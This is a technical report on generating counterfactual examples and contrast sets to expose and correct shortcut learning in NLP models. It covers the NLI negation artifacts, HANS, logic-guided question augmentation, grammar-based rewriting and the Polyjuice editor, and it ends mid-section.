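# Automatic generation of counterfactual data and contrast sets to correct systematic model errors

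## Systematic errors, counterfactual examples and contrast sets

Counterfactual data generation makes small edits to existing examples in order to test and retrain machine-learning models, mostly language models. A person or a program takes an example with a known correct answer, changes a few words, and determines whether the correct answer has changed. The edited examples can show that a model relies on the wrong feature of its input, and adding them to the training data may reduce that reliance. Researchers built the first sizeable collections by hand in 2019 and 2020 and soon began to automate the work.

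The methods in this report target systematic errors, which are failures that recur across a describable class of inputs. Scattered mistakes with nothing in common are a separate problem.

### A shortcut through negation

Many of the examples in this field come from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For the two standard English datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

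Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, collected wrong answers from one of the best MultiNLI models at the time and sorted them by apparent cause. In one case the premise was "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" and the hypothesis was "The broadway production of The Lion King is no longer enthusiastically attended." The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model answered "contradiction", probably because of the word "no". Strong negation words accounted for 13% of the errors in the sample.

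The training data helps explain this mistake. Workers who had to write something definitely false about a premise could do so quickly by adding "not" or "nobody", and many did. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. They also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Negation was only one of several clues it could use; vague words, for instance, pointed to entailment. The pattern also appears in the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), where the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in hypotheses written by lay writers, compared with one of the top three in those written by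 experts.

Negation is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. Other authors call this an "artifact" or a "spurious correlation".

### Why the ordinary test set misses it

Developers usually split one pool of examples at random into training and test sets. If negation correlates with contradiction in the pool, it does so in both sets, so a model that learns this shortcut in training also benefits from it on the test. The data can still contain counterexamples. Naik and colleagues found theirs in ordinary development data by reading errors one at a time. But counterexamples are too rare to change the overall score much, and for some shortcuts there may be none.

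Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, explain the problem with a two-dimensional picture. Each possible input is a point on a plane, coloured by its correct answer. The decision boundary, where the correct answer changes, is complicated, but data collection leaves whole regions of the plane empty, so a much simpler line can separate the collected points. The model learns this simpler line and scores well on the test set, because the test points leave the same regions empty. A larger sample collected in the same way would not help, since it would have the same gaps.

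### Challenge sets

One response is to build a challenge set, which tests for a particular suspected shortcut. Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. This does not change the correct answer, but their best model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%. Appending "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered the same model's accuracy to 47.2%. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the strange extra clause, and perhaps eight points from the "not". Across their six models, the clause with "not" lowered accuracy by between three and ten points more than the clause without it.

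HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI, has a cleaner design. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". Two narrower versions of the rule apply to unbroken stretches of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced") and to complete grammatical units ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept"). For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI, and it scored about 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS it answered "entailment" for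 nearly every pair, and it scored 0% when a template swapped the subject and object.

Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage BERT from relying on the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut, about negation, while keeping the overlap rule.

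They then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, and most models did very well on HANS afterwards. The improvement carried over only partly to templates they had held back and to a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). When the added data included passive sentences that do not entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT got 0% on the passives that do. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that passives mean "no entailment".

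### Contrast sets and consistency

A challenge set tests only for weaknesses its builders thought of, and its template sentences can look quite unlike the data the model was meant to handle. Gardner and colleagues proposed staying closer to the original test set by starting from a real test example, the pivot. In the picture above, their method samples points from a small ball around the pivot, mostly on the other side of the true boundary. If the model's simple line is in the wrong place, the model will misclassify some of these neighbours.

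A counterfactual example is a copy of an existing example with a small, meaningful edit. The edit is label-flipping if it changes the correct answer and label-preserving if it does not. A contrast set is a test example together with close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. Formally, Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around an input *x* as the set of all pairs (*x′*, *y′*) with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* is a distance function and *y′* is the correct label of *x′*. They define a contrast set as any sample from this boundary. They do not specify *d* for sentences because they found it more useful to let experts judge which edits count as small.

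Consistency is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every member right. Take an invented model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation and is otherwise always correct, and give it three contrast sets:

| Set | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original | The bakery is open every Sunday. | The bakery is never open on Sundays. | contradiction | contradiction |
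| 1, variant | The bakery is shut every Sunday. | The bakery is never open on Sundays. | entailment | **contradiction** |
| 1, variant | The bakery is open every Sunday. | The bakery is open on Sundays. | entailment | entailment |
| 2, original | A man is asleep on a bench. | The man is sleeping. | entailment | entailment |
| 2, variant | A man is asleep on a bench. | The man is sprinting. | contradiction | contradiction |
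| 2, variant | A man is asleep on a bench. | The man is sleeping after a long shift. | neutral | neutral |
| 3, original | The train left at noon. | The train did not leave. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 3, variant | The train left at noon. | The train did not leave on time. | neutral | **contradiction** |
| 3, variant | The train left at noon. | The train left. | entailment | entailment |

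The model scores 100% on the three originals and 78% (7/9) on all nine examples. Only the second set is free of errors, so consistency is 33% (1/3). Consistency becomes a stricter measure as sets grow. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would have a consistency of 81% on sets of two and 59% on sets of five. Consistency figures are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different set sizes.

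Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores are percentages, measuring accuracy for some datasets and exact match or overlap with the correct answer for others.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
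| MATRES | which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | questions that need pronouns resolved | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | applying a stated cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
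| BoolQ | yes/no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The parsing result is the most informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase modifies "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser usually has only two reasonable choices, so a consistency of 17.3% means that it almost always made the same choice regardless of the phrase's wording.

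The edited examples may be harder than the originals, which could explain some of the drop in model scores. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, each person on examples that someone else had edited. Their scores fell least on IMDb, by 0.4 points, while the model's fell by 9.6, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the model's drop there. It is a more plausible explanation for Quoref, where human scores fell most, by 6.8 points. A contrast set also samples only a few points near each pivot, so it can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary there but can't establish that the boundary is correct.

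### Edited examples as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already used edited examples as training data. They hired crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For NLI, workers rewrote the hypothesis in SNLI pairs and kept the premise fixed, once for each of the two other labels. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis fixed. Three other workers checked the label of each NLI pair, and about 9% of the data failed this check.

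Models trained on the original reviews did worse on the revised ones. The accuracy of a small recurrent network fell from 79.3% on original reviews to 55.7% on revised ones, not far above chance. BERT's fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training the recurrent network on both kinds of review raised its accuracy to 81.5% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones.

The NLI edits address the negation shortcut directly, because when the same hypothesis appears under several premises with different labels, a model can no longer infer the label from its wording alone. A hypothesis-only classifier trained only on revised pairs did no better than chance on such pairs. BERT trained on the full half-million SNLI pairs scored 90.4% on the ordinary test and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. When trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them revised, it scored 73.5% on the ordinary test and 64.6% on the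 revised-premise pairs.

Adding counterfactual examples to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation. The gains should be discounted somewhat, because the same workers wrote the revised test and training examples under the same instructions. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the editing left a recognisable trace. Results on unedited text are better evidence. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1% when trained on the mixed data and 80.0% when trained on the same amount of original data, and it gained about four points on both Twitter messages and Yelp reviews.

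### Two complaints about editing by hand

The first complaint about manual rewriting is that it is slow and expensive. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an automatic editor, reports that crowd workers take four to five minutes per rewritten example. Kaushik and colleagues' pilot figures agree, at five minutes for a review and four for an NLI sentence, and their whole study cost $10,778. Experts were often quicker. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but ten to fifteen minutes for each parsed sentence. This is manageable for a test set but not for training data, since one edit for each of SNLI's half-million pairs, at four minutes apiece, would take over 33,000 hours.

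The second complaint is that human editors systematically omit certain kinds of edit. Wu and colleagues suggest that an editor given "It is great for kids" may well think of changing "great" to "not great" but miss the change from "kids" to "no one", which also negates the sentence. This is an illustration, and they did not measure how often it happens. Kaushik and colleagues' data provide some indirect support. They gave each review to two workers and found that the places the workers edited overlapped by only about a quarter, so any single revision covers a small part of what could have changed. If the omissions follow a pattern, a model could learn to handle the usual edits and still fail on the rest.

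*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) had already generated counterfactual examples without human rewriting, using a program that swaps gendered words. It coined the name "counterfactual data augmentation" for this method. "The doctor ran because he is late" becomes "The doctor ran because she is late", and both versions go into the training data. If *c* is the swap and *D* the set of examples (*x*, *y*), the new training set is *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*)}. The label *y* stays the same so that the model learns that gender makes no difference to it. In a system that works out which words refer to the same person, the augmentation cut the paper's measure of occupational gender bias by 66% and left accuracy intact.

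The simplest version needs only a list of word pairs, 124 of them according to *It's All in the Name* (2019). Such lists produce errors when words have several meanings. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) reports that one such program turned "her Bachelor and Masters" into "his Spinster and Mistresses". The approach is still in use, however, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes variants that replace the original sentences instead of adding to them.

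Gender swapping was easy to automate because the program never has to work out a new answer, as it would for label-flipping edits. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could make label-flipping edits in most cases, since detecting when an edit changes the correct answer would seem to require the ability that the model lacks. All automatic methods have to get around this circularity.

### Two neighbouring ideas

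Adversarial examples also involve small edits, but an attacker looks for edits that change the model's answer without changing the correct one, and usually uses a particular model to find them. In contrast sets written by experts, most edits change the correct answer. The experts write them without looking at any model's output, so that the set is not tailored to one model's quirks.

The word "counterfactual" is also used more loosely for these methods than in the strict causal sense, which requires a model of what causes what. With such a model, one holds the background circumstances fixed, sets one variable to a different value, and computes what would have followed. Kaushik and colleagues borrow the idea that a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the label the same, but they say that they do not use the mathematics of causality. Each of their counterfactual reviews is one person's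 guess at how the text might have read, since nobody has a causal model of how a film review is written.

### The five steps

By hand or by machine, the procedure has the same five steps:

1. Choose an existing example.
2. Edit it.
3. Assign a label to the result.
4. Filter out edits that are ungrammatical, too far from the original or wrongly labelled.
5. Test a model on what remains, or train on it.

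For the third step, Lu and colleagues copied the old label. Kaushik and colleagues chose the new label first, asked people to edit the text to match it, and then had other people check the NLI pairs. Automation changes who or what does each step, and an error in one step carries over to the next. If the filter misses a wrong label, the model is trained on it.

Most of the founding experiments used BERT and related small, fine-tuned models from 2019 to 2022, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

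## Deriving new questions and answers from logical rules

Some label-flipping edits avoid the circularity that worried Gardner and colleagues, because the new answer follows logically from the old one. If the answer to "Who is older, Alice or Bob?" is "Alice", then the answer to "Who is younger, Alice or Bob?" is "Bob". A program can derive the second answer from the first without any other information about either person.

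*Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) built a method on this idea, using three datasets in which each question comes with a passage. WIQA questions ask whether a change would lead to more of some effect, less of it, or no difference. QuaRel questions offer two options, and the HotpotQA questions used in the tests compare two people or things named in the passage. The model, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, often gave contradictory answers. On HotpotQA, for example, it picked the same plant when asked which of two species is native to Asia and when asked which is not.

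### Reversing a question

The symmetric rule replaces a question and its answer with their opposites. In one QuaRel passage, someone looks at the sun from Earth and from Mercury. The question is on which planet the sun would appear larger, and the answer is Mercury. The program finds "larger" in a dictionary of antonyms, replaces it with "smaller", and changes the answer to the only other option, Earth.

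The dictionary has only 64 pairs of opposites, and the same pairs served for all three datasets. To build it, annotators went through the 500 most frequent verbs, 500 adjectives and 50 verb phrases in the WIQA and QuaRel training data, picked out those that express a direction, such as "increase" or "earlier", and wrote down their opposites. The program can also add or remove a "not" when a question fits a template such as "which … is".

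WIQA needs an extra step because each question has both a cause and an effect. Reversing one of them swaps the answers "more" and "less", while reversing both leaves the answer unchanged. An answer of "no effect" always stays the same. For example, the answer to "If the person has his ears more protected, will less sound be detected?" is "more". After the program changes "more protected" to "less protected", the answer becomes "less".

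### Joining two questions

The transitive rule applies to WIQA's causal questions. One passage describes rain seeping into wood, and the dataset has two questions about it:

1. If a tsunami happens, will the wood be more moist? (more)
2. If the wood is more moist, is more weathering occurring? (more)

The effect in the first question is the cause in the second, so the program drops this shared middle step and asks whether a tsunami leads to more weathering. The program joins questions only when the first answer is "more". The new question then takes the second question's answer, which is "more" here but could also be "less".

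*WIQA* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, had already found that models were far from consistent on such chains. WIQA does contain some related questions: Asai and Hajishirzi counted 3,238 symmetric and 4,287 transitive examples in it, and another 50,732 symmetric pairs and 1,609 transitive triples that the rules could supply. QuaRel and HotpotQA had no such related questions in their training data, so a model could largely ignore the difference between "larger" and "smaller" with little penalty. The program added a random sample of its generated examples: 24,715 to WIQA's roughly 30,000, 836 to QuaRel's 2,000, and 3,538 to HotpotQA's 90,000.

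### When the free label is wrong

The program computes the new label from the old one, so no one has to annotate the new question. This works only if the old label is right, the edit reverses the question, and there is exactly one opposite answer. The last condition fails with three options, because knowing which of three planets is largest does not tell you which is smallest.

Words with several meanings also cause problems. The dictionary pairs "raise" with "drop", which works for prices, but it would turn "Which player dropped the ball?" into "Which player raised the ball?", whose answer need not be the other player. The transitive rule also assumes that the first cause affects the final outcome only through the shared event, but a tsunami might wash the wood away before it can weather. Asai and Hajishirzi do not report how many of their derived labels were wrong.

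### A loss that rewards agreement

A model can train on the derived questions like any others. Asai and Hajishirzi also tried adding a penalty for inconsistency, one of several losses that researchers have defined over pairs of examples. The full objective is

L = L_task + λ_sym L_sym + λ_trans L_trans

L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the two λs are weights. The symmetric loss is

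L_sym = |log p(a|q,p) − log p(a_aug|q_aug,p)|

Here p(a|q,p) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer a, given question q and passage p. The label "aug" marks the derived question and its answer. The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, even if both are tiny. The table shows three cases, where the task loss is the sum of −log p (natural log) over both questions.

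| Probability of correct answer, original | Probability of correct answer, reversed | Task loss | L_sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0 |

In the last row, the model is confidently wrong on both questions and L_sym is zero, so only the task loss pushes it towards the right answers. A model in the second row could remove the inconsistency by getting worse on the original question. That would lower L_sym by 2.20 and raise the task loss by the same amount, so with λ_sym below 1 the total loss would rise.

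The transitive loss compares the joined question with the two it came from:

L_trans = |log p(a₁|q₁,p) + log p(a₂|q₂,p) − log p(a_trans|q_trans,p)|

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the model gives 0.9 to each of the first two answers, the loss is zero when it gives 0.81 to the third. If it gives the third 0.3, the loss is 0.99, which is desirable. But if it gives the third 0.95, the loss is 0.16, which slightly penalizes the model for giving a correct conclusion a higher probability than the product of the first two. This penalty isn't logically necessary, since the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

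Early in training, most of the model's answers are unreliable, so making them agree has little benefit. Asai and Hajishirzi therefore set both λs to zero for the first few passes through the data, then switched the penalties on.

### What the rules achieved in 2020

The scores below are development-set accuracy for WIQA and QuaRel, and F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for HotpotQA's comparison questions. A violation occurs when the model's answers break one of the two rules. All figures are percentages.

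| Dataset | Training | Score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | original data | 74.9 | 12.0 |
| WIQA | with derived questions | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| WIQA | with derived questions and consistency loss | 77.0 | 5.8 |
| QuaRel | original data | 81.1 | 19.2 |
| QuaRel | with derived questions | 84.5 | 13.3 |
| QuaRel | with derived questions and consistency loss | 85.1 | 10.3 |
| HotpotQA | original data | 75.5 | 65.2 |
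| HotpotQA | with derived questions | 78.0 | 6.3 |
| HotpotQA | with derived questions and consistency loss | 76.9 | 7.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the derived questions. Adding the consistency loss helped a little on WIQA and more on QuaRel, but made both numbers slightly worse on HotpotQA. The loss did correct some individual errors. For example, RoBERTa trained with the derived questions but without the loss still answered "more" to both versions of the question about protected ears, and with the loss added it got both right.

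HotpotQA violations fell by a factor of ten, while the ordinary score rose by 2.5 points. Since HotpotQA and QuaRel had no opposite pairs in training, the pairs used to measure their violations presumably come from the same rules as the added examples. If so, the fall shows that RoBERTa learned to handle these particular reversals but is weak evidence of broader improvement.

The gains were largest when data was scarce. With a fifth of WIQA, about 6,000 questions, the full method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.9%, nearly matching RoBERTa trained on the whole dataset without the method. Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023), however, applied the same two rules to WIQA in their *GLUECons* benchmark and found that such consistency rules helped less with less data. They attributed this to small samples containing few related questions for the rules to connect. Asai and Hajishirzi's program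 avoids this shortage by generating the missing questions.

To test whether any extra data would have had the same effect, they also generated examples without logical rules, by paraphrasing verbs and adjectives with WordNet, a dictionary database. On WIQA this left violations at 12.3%, compared with 12.0% for the original data, so the logical rules clearly mattered there. The result on QuaRel is less clear, because paraphrasing cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, almost as far as the derived questions did, and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. QuaRel has only 2,000 training questions, so perhaps more examples of almost any kind would have helped.

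The larger limit is that someone must notice an error and state it as a rule. If the error is that RoBERTa ignores antonyms in comparisons, the rule needs only a dictionary of antonyms and a scheme for relabelling the answers. If a model misreads sarcasm, there is no list of words to swap and no formula for the new answer. Swapping a single antonym also can't handle questions that take several steps to answer, though the later method Break, Perturb, Build applies rules to the individual steps.

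### Rewriting sentences with a grammar

A richer set of rules needs some knowledge of sentence structure. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) takes this knowledge from the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists spent more than twenty years writing by hand. The program parses a sentence into a representation of its meaning, which records who did what to whom and in what tense. A rule changes one part of that representation, such as the tense. The grammar then generates sentences that express the new meaning, and the program uses the language model GPT-2 to select the most natural one. Unlike the HANS templates, this method works on sentences that people wrote.

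Li and colleagues wrote rules for seven phenomena, including passives, negation and tense, and used some of them to build contrast sets for NLI. Making both the premise and the hypothesis passive keeps the label, and so does rewriting both in the form "It is Alice who is driving a car". Adding "may" to the premise makes the label neutral, because "Alice may be driving a car" does not establish what Alice is doing. Putting one sentence in the past and the other in the future also makes the label neutral.

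They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI, first without and then with transformed examples. Its accuracy on the transformed pairs was as follows (%):

| Edit | New label | Original training data | Augmented training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| both sentences passive | unchanged | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| both in the form "It is … who" | unchanged | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| "may" in the premise | neutral | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| past and future, one order | neutral | 5.4 | 99.1 |
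| past and future, other order | neutral | 42.0 | 99.6 |

Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed. However, the program's labels were not always reliable. When three experts checked 100 transformed pairs, they agreed with the program's label 92% of the time for label-preserving edits but only 76% for label-changing ones. For example, "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating" despite the difference in tense. Since the model matched 99% of labels when experts accepted only about three quarters of them, it probably learned the program's mistakes as well.

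RoBERTa could also have reached 99% by associating "may" in the premise and mismatched tenses with the label "neutral", because every pair with either feature has that label. BERT did much the same with passives in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for RoBERTa. RoBERTa also scored between 76% and 98% on combinations of edits that were new to it, such as mismatched tenses plus a passive, but those pairs were all neutral too. A better test would include pairs that contain "may" but have a different label.

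Coverage is another weakness. The program could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the resulting data leans towards simple ones.

### Finding the words that decide the label

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, use a program to find the words to replace in a sentiment classification task. In Amazon's Kindle reviews, "free" often appears in negative reviews, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", so a simple classifier learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. The word that makes this review negative is "boring". Wang and Culotta call words like "boring" causal, meaning that they would determine the label if everything else stayed the same.

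The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each listed word, search for two reviews with opposite labels that are nearly identical once the word is removed from one and another listed word from the other. "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long" were one such match. If the best match is close enough, treat the word as causal.
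3. Look up antonyms, keeping only those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign.
4. Replace every causal word in a review with an antonym and flip the label.

The search was fairly precise but found few words. Human annotators judged 27 of the 32 words it picked on IMDb to be causal, and 19 of the 23 it picked on Kindle. The example above becomes "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me", labelled positive. If every review containing "free" had such a copy, the word would occur equally often under both labels and would not help predict the label. In practice many reviews contain no word the program recognises, and the weight of "free" only shrank from −1.41 to −0.92.

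An advantage of this design over Asai and Hajishirzi's rules is that nobody has to identify the shortcut. The rule specifies which words should matter, and anything else that correlates with the label loses some of its influence.

On full IMDb reviews, however, the generated examples raised accuracy on human-edited reviews from 61.5% to 74.4% but lowered it on the originals from 81.6% to 74.2%. When people chose the causal words from the whole vocabulary, accuracy was 85.7% on the edited reviews and 77.3% on the originals. On Kindle reviews, the human-chosen words raised accuracy on edited reviews from 51.4% to 72.0% but lowered it on the originals from 88.8% to 75.2%.

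Wang and Culotta attribute the losses to the shortcuts, which still help on the original test, but this can't fully explain them. Training on the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote gave 86.9% on edited IMDb reviews and 81.8% on originals, a larger improvement on the edited reviews with no loss on the originals. Crude substitutions are a likelier cause, since swapping a few words in a long review leaves much of the old opinion in place under a new label.

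### Newer models and newer rules

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models still had some trouble with antonyms. They tended to be less accurate when asked, for example, which of two cities is smaller rather than which is larger, though the gap narrowed as models got larger and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

Gu and Chen used similar rules to test stronger systems in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini got all five right for 60.3%. A model with 98.9% accuracy on every version and independent errors would get all five versions right about 95% of the time.

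GPT-5.4 had little trouble with a single negation, the kind of edit that RoBERTa failed on, and answered both the original and the negated version correctly 98.6% of the time. It did worst on stacked negation, as in "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", where it was fully consistent in half the cases. With more reasoning effort, it was fully consistent in 94% of these cases, but it began to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that did have an answer, and its overall consistency stayed at 86.6%. The test sentences are stilted and built from templates, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such contradictions occur in normal use.

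Rule-based generation has moved towards formal logic. *LFC-DA* (Li, 2025) translates statements into propositional formulas, derives new formulas from them by rule, and has a language model put the results into words. This allows more varied examples than an antonym list, but the label is right only if the model words the formula correctly. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a training method that uses logical structure to make answers more stable. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on implications and tested on other equivalent forms, including double negation. The rate of inconsistent answers fell from above 30% to between 14% and 22% with two kinds of reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 16% with ordinary fine-tuning.

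## Language models trained to make controlled edits

A language model trained on examples of edits can rewrite sentences much more freely than a rule-based program, which can make only the edits that someone has written a rule for. After a free rewrite, however, no formula links the old label to the new one, so the new label has to come from another source. Polyjuice, the editor that Wu and colleagues released in 2021, leaves labelling to people. Tailor, which Wu co-wrote later that year, gives the user finer control over the edit.

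### Control codes

Ordinary training teaches a language model to continue a text, not to edit one. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first two words of a sentence, it wrote something mostly unrelated to the original. The word-level edit distance between the two averaged 0.70, where 0 means the sentences are identical. Polyjuice, which is GPT-2 trained further on pairs of similar sentences, made edits with an average distance of 0.25.

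A control code is a tag in the generator's input that specifies the kind of output wanted. The idea comes from *CTRL* (2019), a language model whose developers put a code in front of every training text. CTRL therefore learned p(x|c), the probability of a text x given a code c, instead of p(x). According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, including "Reviews" for writing reviews. Polyjuice also conditions on an original sentence, so it learns p(x̂|x,c), where x̂ is the edited version of x. Its codes describe how the edited sentence should differ from the original.

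A complete Polyjuice training prompt has four parts:

1. the original sentence, "It is great for kids."
2. the code, "negation"
3. the sentence with blanks where the changes go, "It is ___ great for ___."
4. the words that fill the blanks, "not" and "children"

Together they give "It is not great for children." The user must supply the original sentence. If they supply nothing else, Polyjuice chooses the code, the blanks and the fillers. For more control, the user can also supply the code, or the code and the blanks. A blank can cover a single word, a phrase or the whole sentence.

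There are eight codes. The table applies each of them to "A dog is embraced by the woman."

| Code | Type of change | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| negation | add or remove a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | change a number or quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | move or swap phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical | replace one word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
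| resemantic | replace a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | add a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | remove a short phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | change the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

### Training and filtering Polyjuice

The training data consists of 186,451 sentence pairs. Most come from six existing collections, including the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote, Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, the HANS templates and a large set of paraphrases. The rest are pairs of similar sentences found in other datasets. A program compared the grammar of the two sentences in each pair and assigned a code. If a pair contained several changes, the program used the code for the change that altered the meaning most, so changing "great" to "not great" outranked changing "kids"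 to "children". Each pair yielded several prompts with blanks of different sizes, for a total of 657,144 prompts.

Only 9,549 of the pairs (5%) are negations and 3,462 (2%) are changes of quantity. Wu and colleagues argue that these codes need only a small sample because they involve a few fixed words such as "not" and "more than". They also acknowledge that the collections make some edits more likely than others. Because people wrote some of the edits in the data, Polyjuice may have some of the omissions it was supposed to avoid.

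The codes work only some of the time. In a test with 300 prompts per code, an attempt succeeded if at least one of the top three outputs contained the requested kind of change. The success rate with the negation code was 47%, compared with 5% for a version of Polyjuice trained without codes. With the quantity code, it was 56%, compared with 50%. The average improvement over all codes was 26 percentage points. Some requests left no room for the change, such as "a dog is embraced by a ___", which is hard to negate by filling the blank.

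Some combinations of code and blanks produce nonsense, so a filter scores the original and the edit with the unmodified GPT-2 and discards the edit if its log-probability is more than 10 lower, either for the whole sentence or for the changed part. If the logarithms are natural, an edit can pass while being about 22,000 times less probable than the original, so the filter removes only the worst cases. Crowd workers judged that a native speaker had probably written 78% of a sample of edited film-review sentences, 76% of edited questions and 86% of edited NLI sentences.

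### People supply the labels

Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice for sentiment analysis, NLI, and deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. Crowd workers saw an original example with its label and three edits of it, then labelled each edit or rejected it as unnatural. Two workers judged each edit, and it stayed in the data only if they agreed on the label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that checking flipped labels for data augmentation still requires human judgment.

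The median time was 10 seconds per NLI edit, or about 36 seconds per usable edit once discarded work is included. Wu and colleagues compare this with roughly two minutes to write an NLI edit by hand, and report a time saving of around 70%. The saving is smaller for contrast sets, because 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label and had to be dropped. If each label took 36 seconds, a usable label-flipping edit would take 60 to 97 seconds, which is within the range that Gardner and colleagues' experts needed to write one for most datasets.

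The resulting contrast sets lowered the scores of publicly available models by about as much as expert-written ones do (all figures in %):

| Task | Originals | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| NLI | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| duplicate questions | 87.5 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

On Gardner and colleagues' sets, by comparison, classification models lost 9.8 points on average and had a consistency of about 64%. The tasks differ, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, the drops probably reflect real errors, because nobody chose the edits to fool the tested model and requiring two workers to agree removes many ambiguous cases.

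### Random edits were not enough

For sentiment, Wu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen edits, requiring only that each original have at least one edit that flipped its label. For NLI and duplicate-question detection, their pilot study suggested that random edits might be no better than the same number of additional ordinary examples. They suspected that Polyjuice generated edits without information about which changes matter for a task, so the edits mostly repeated what the classifier had already learned in pretraining.

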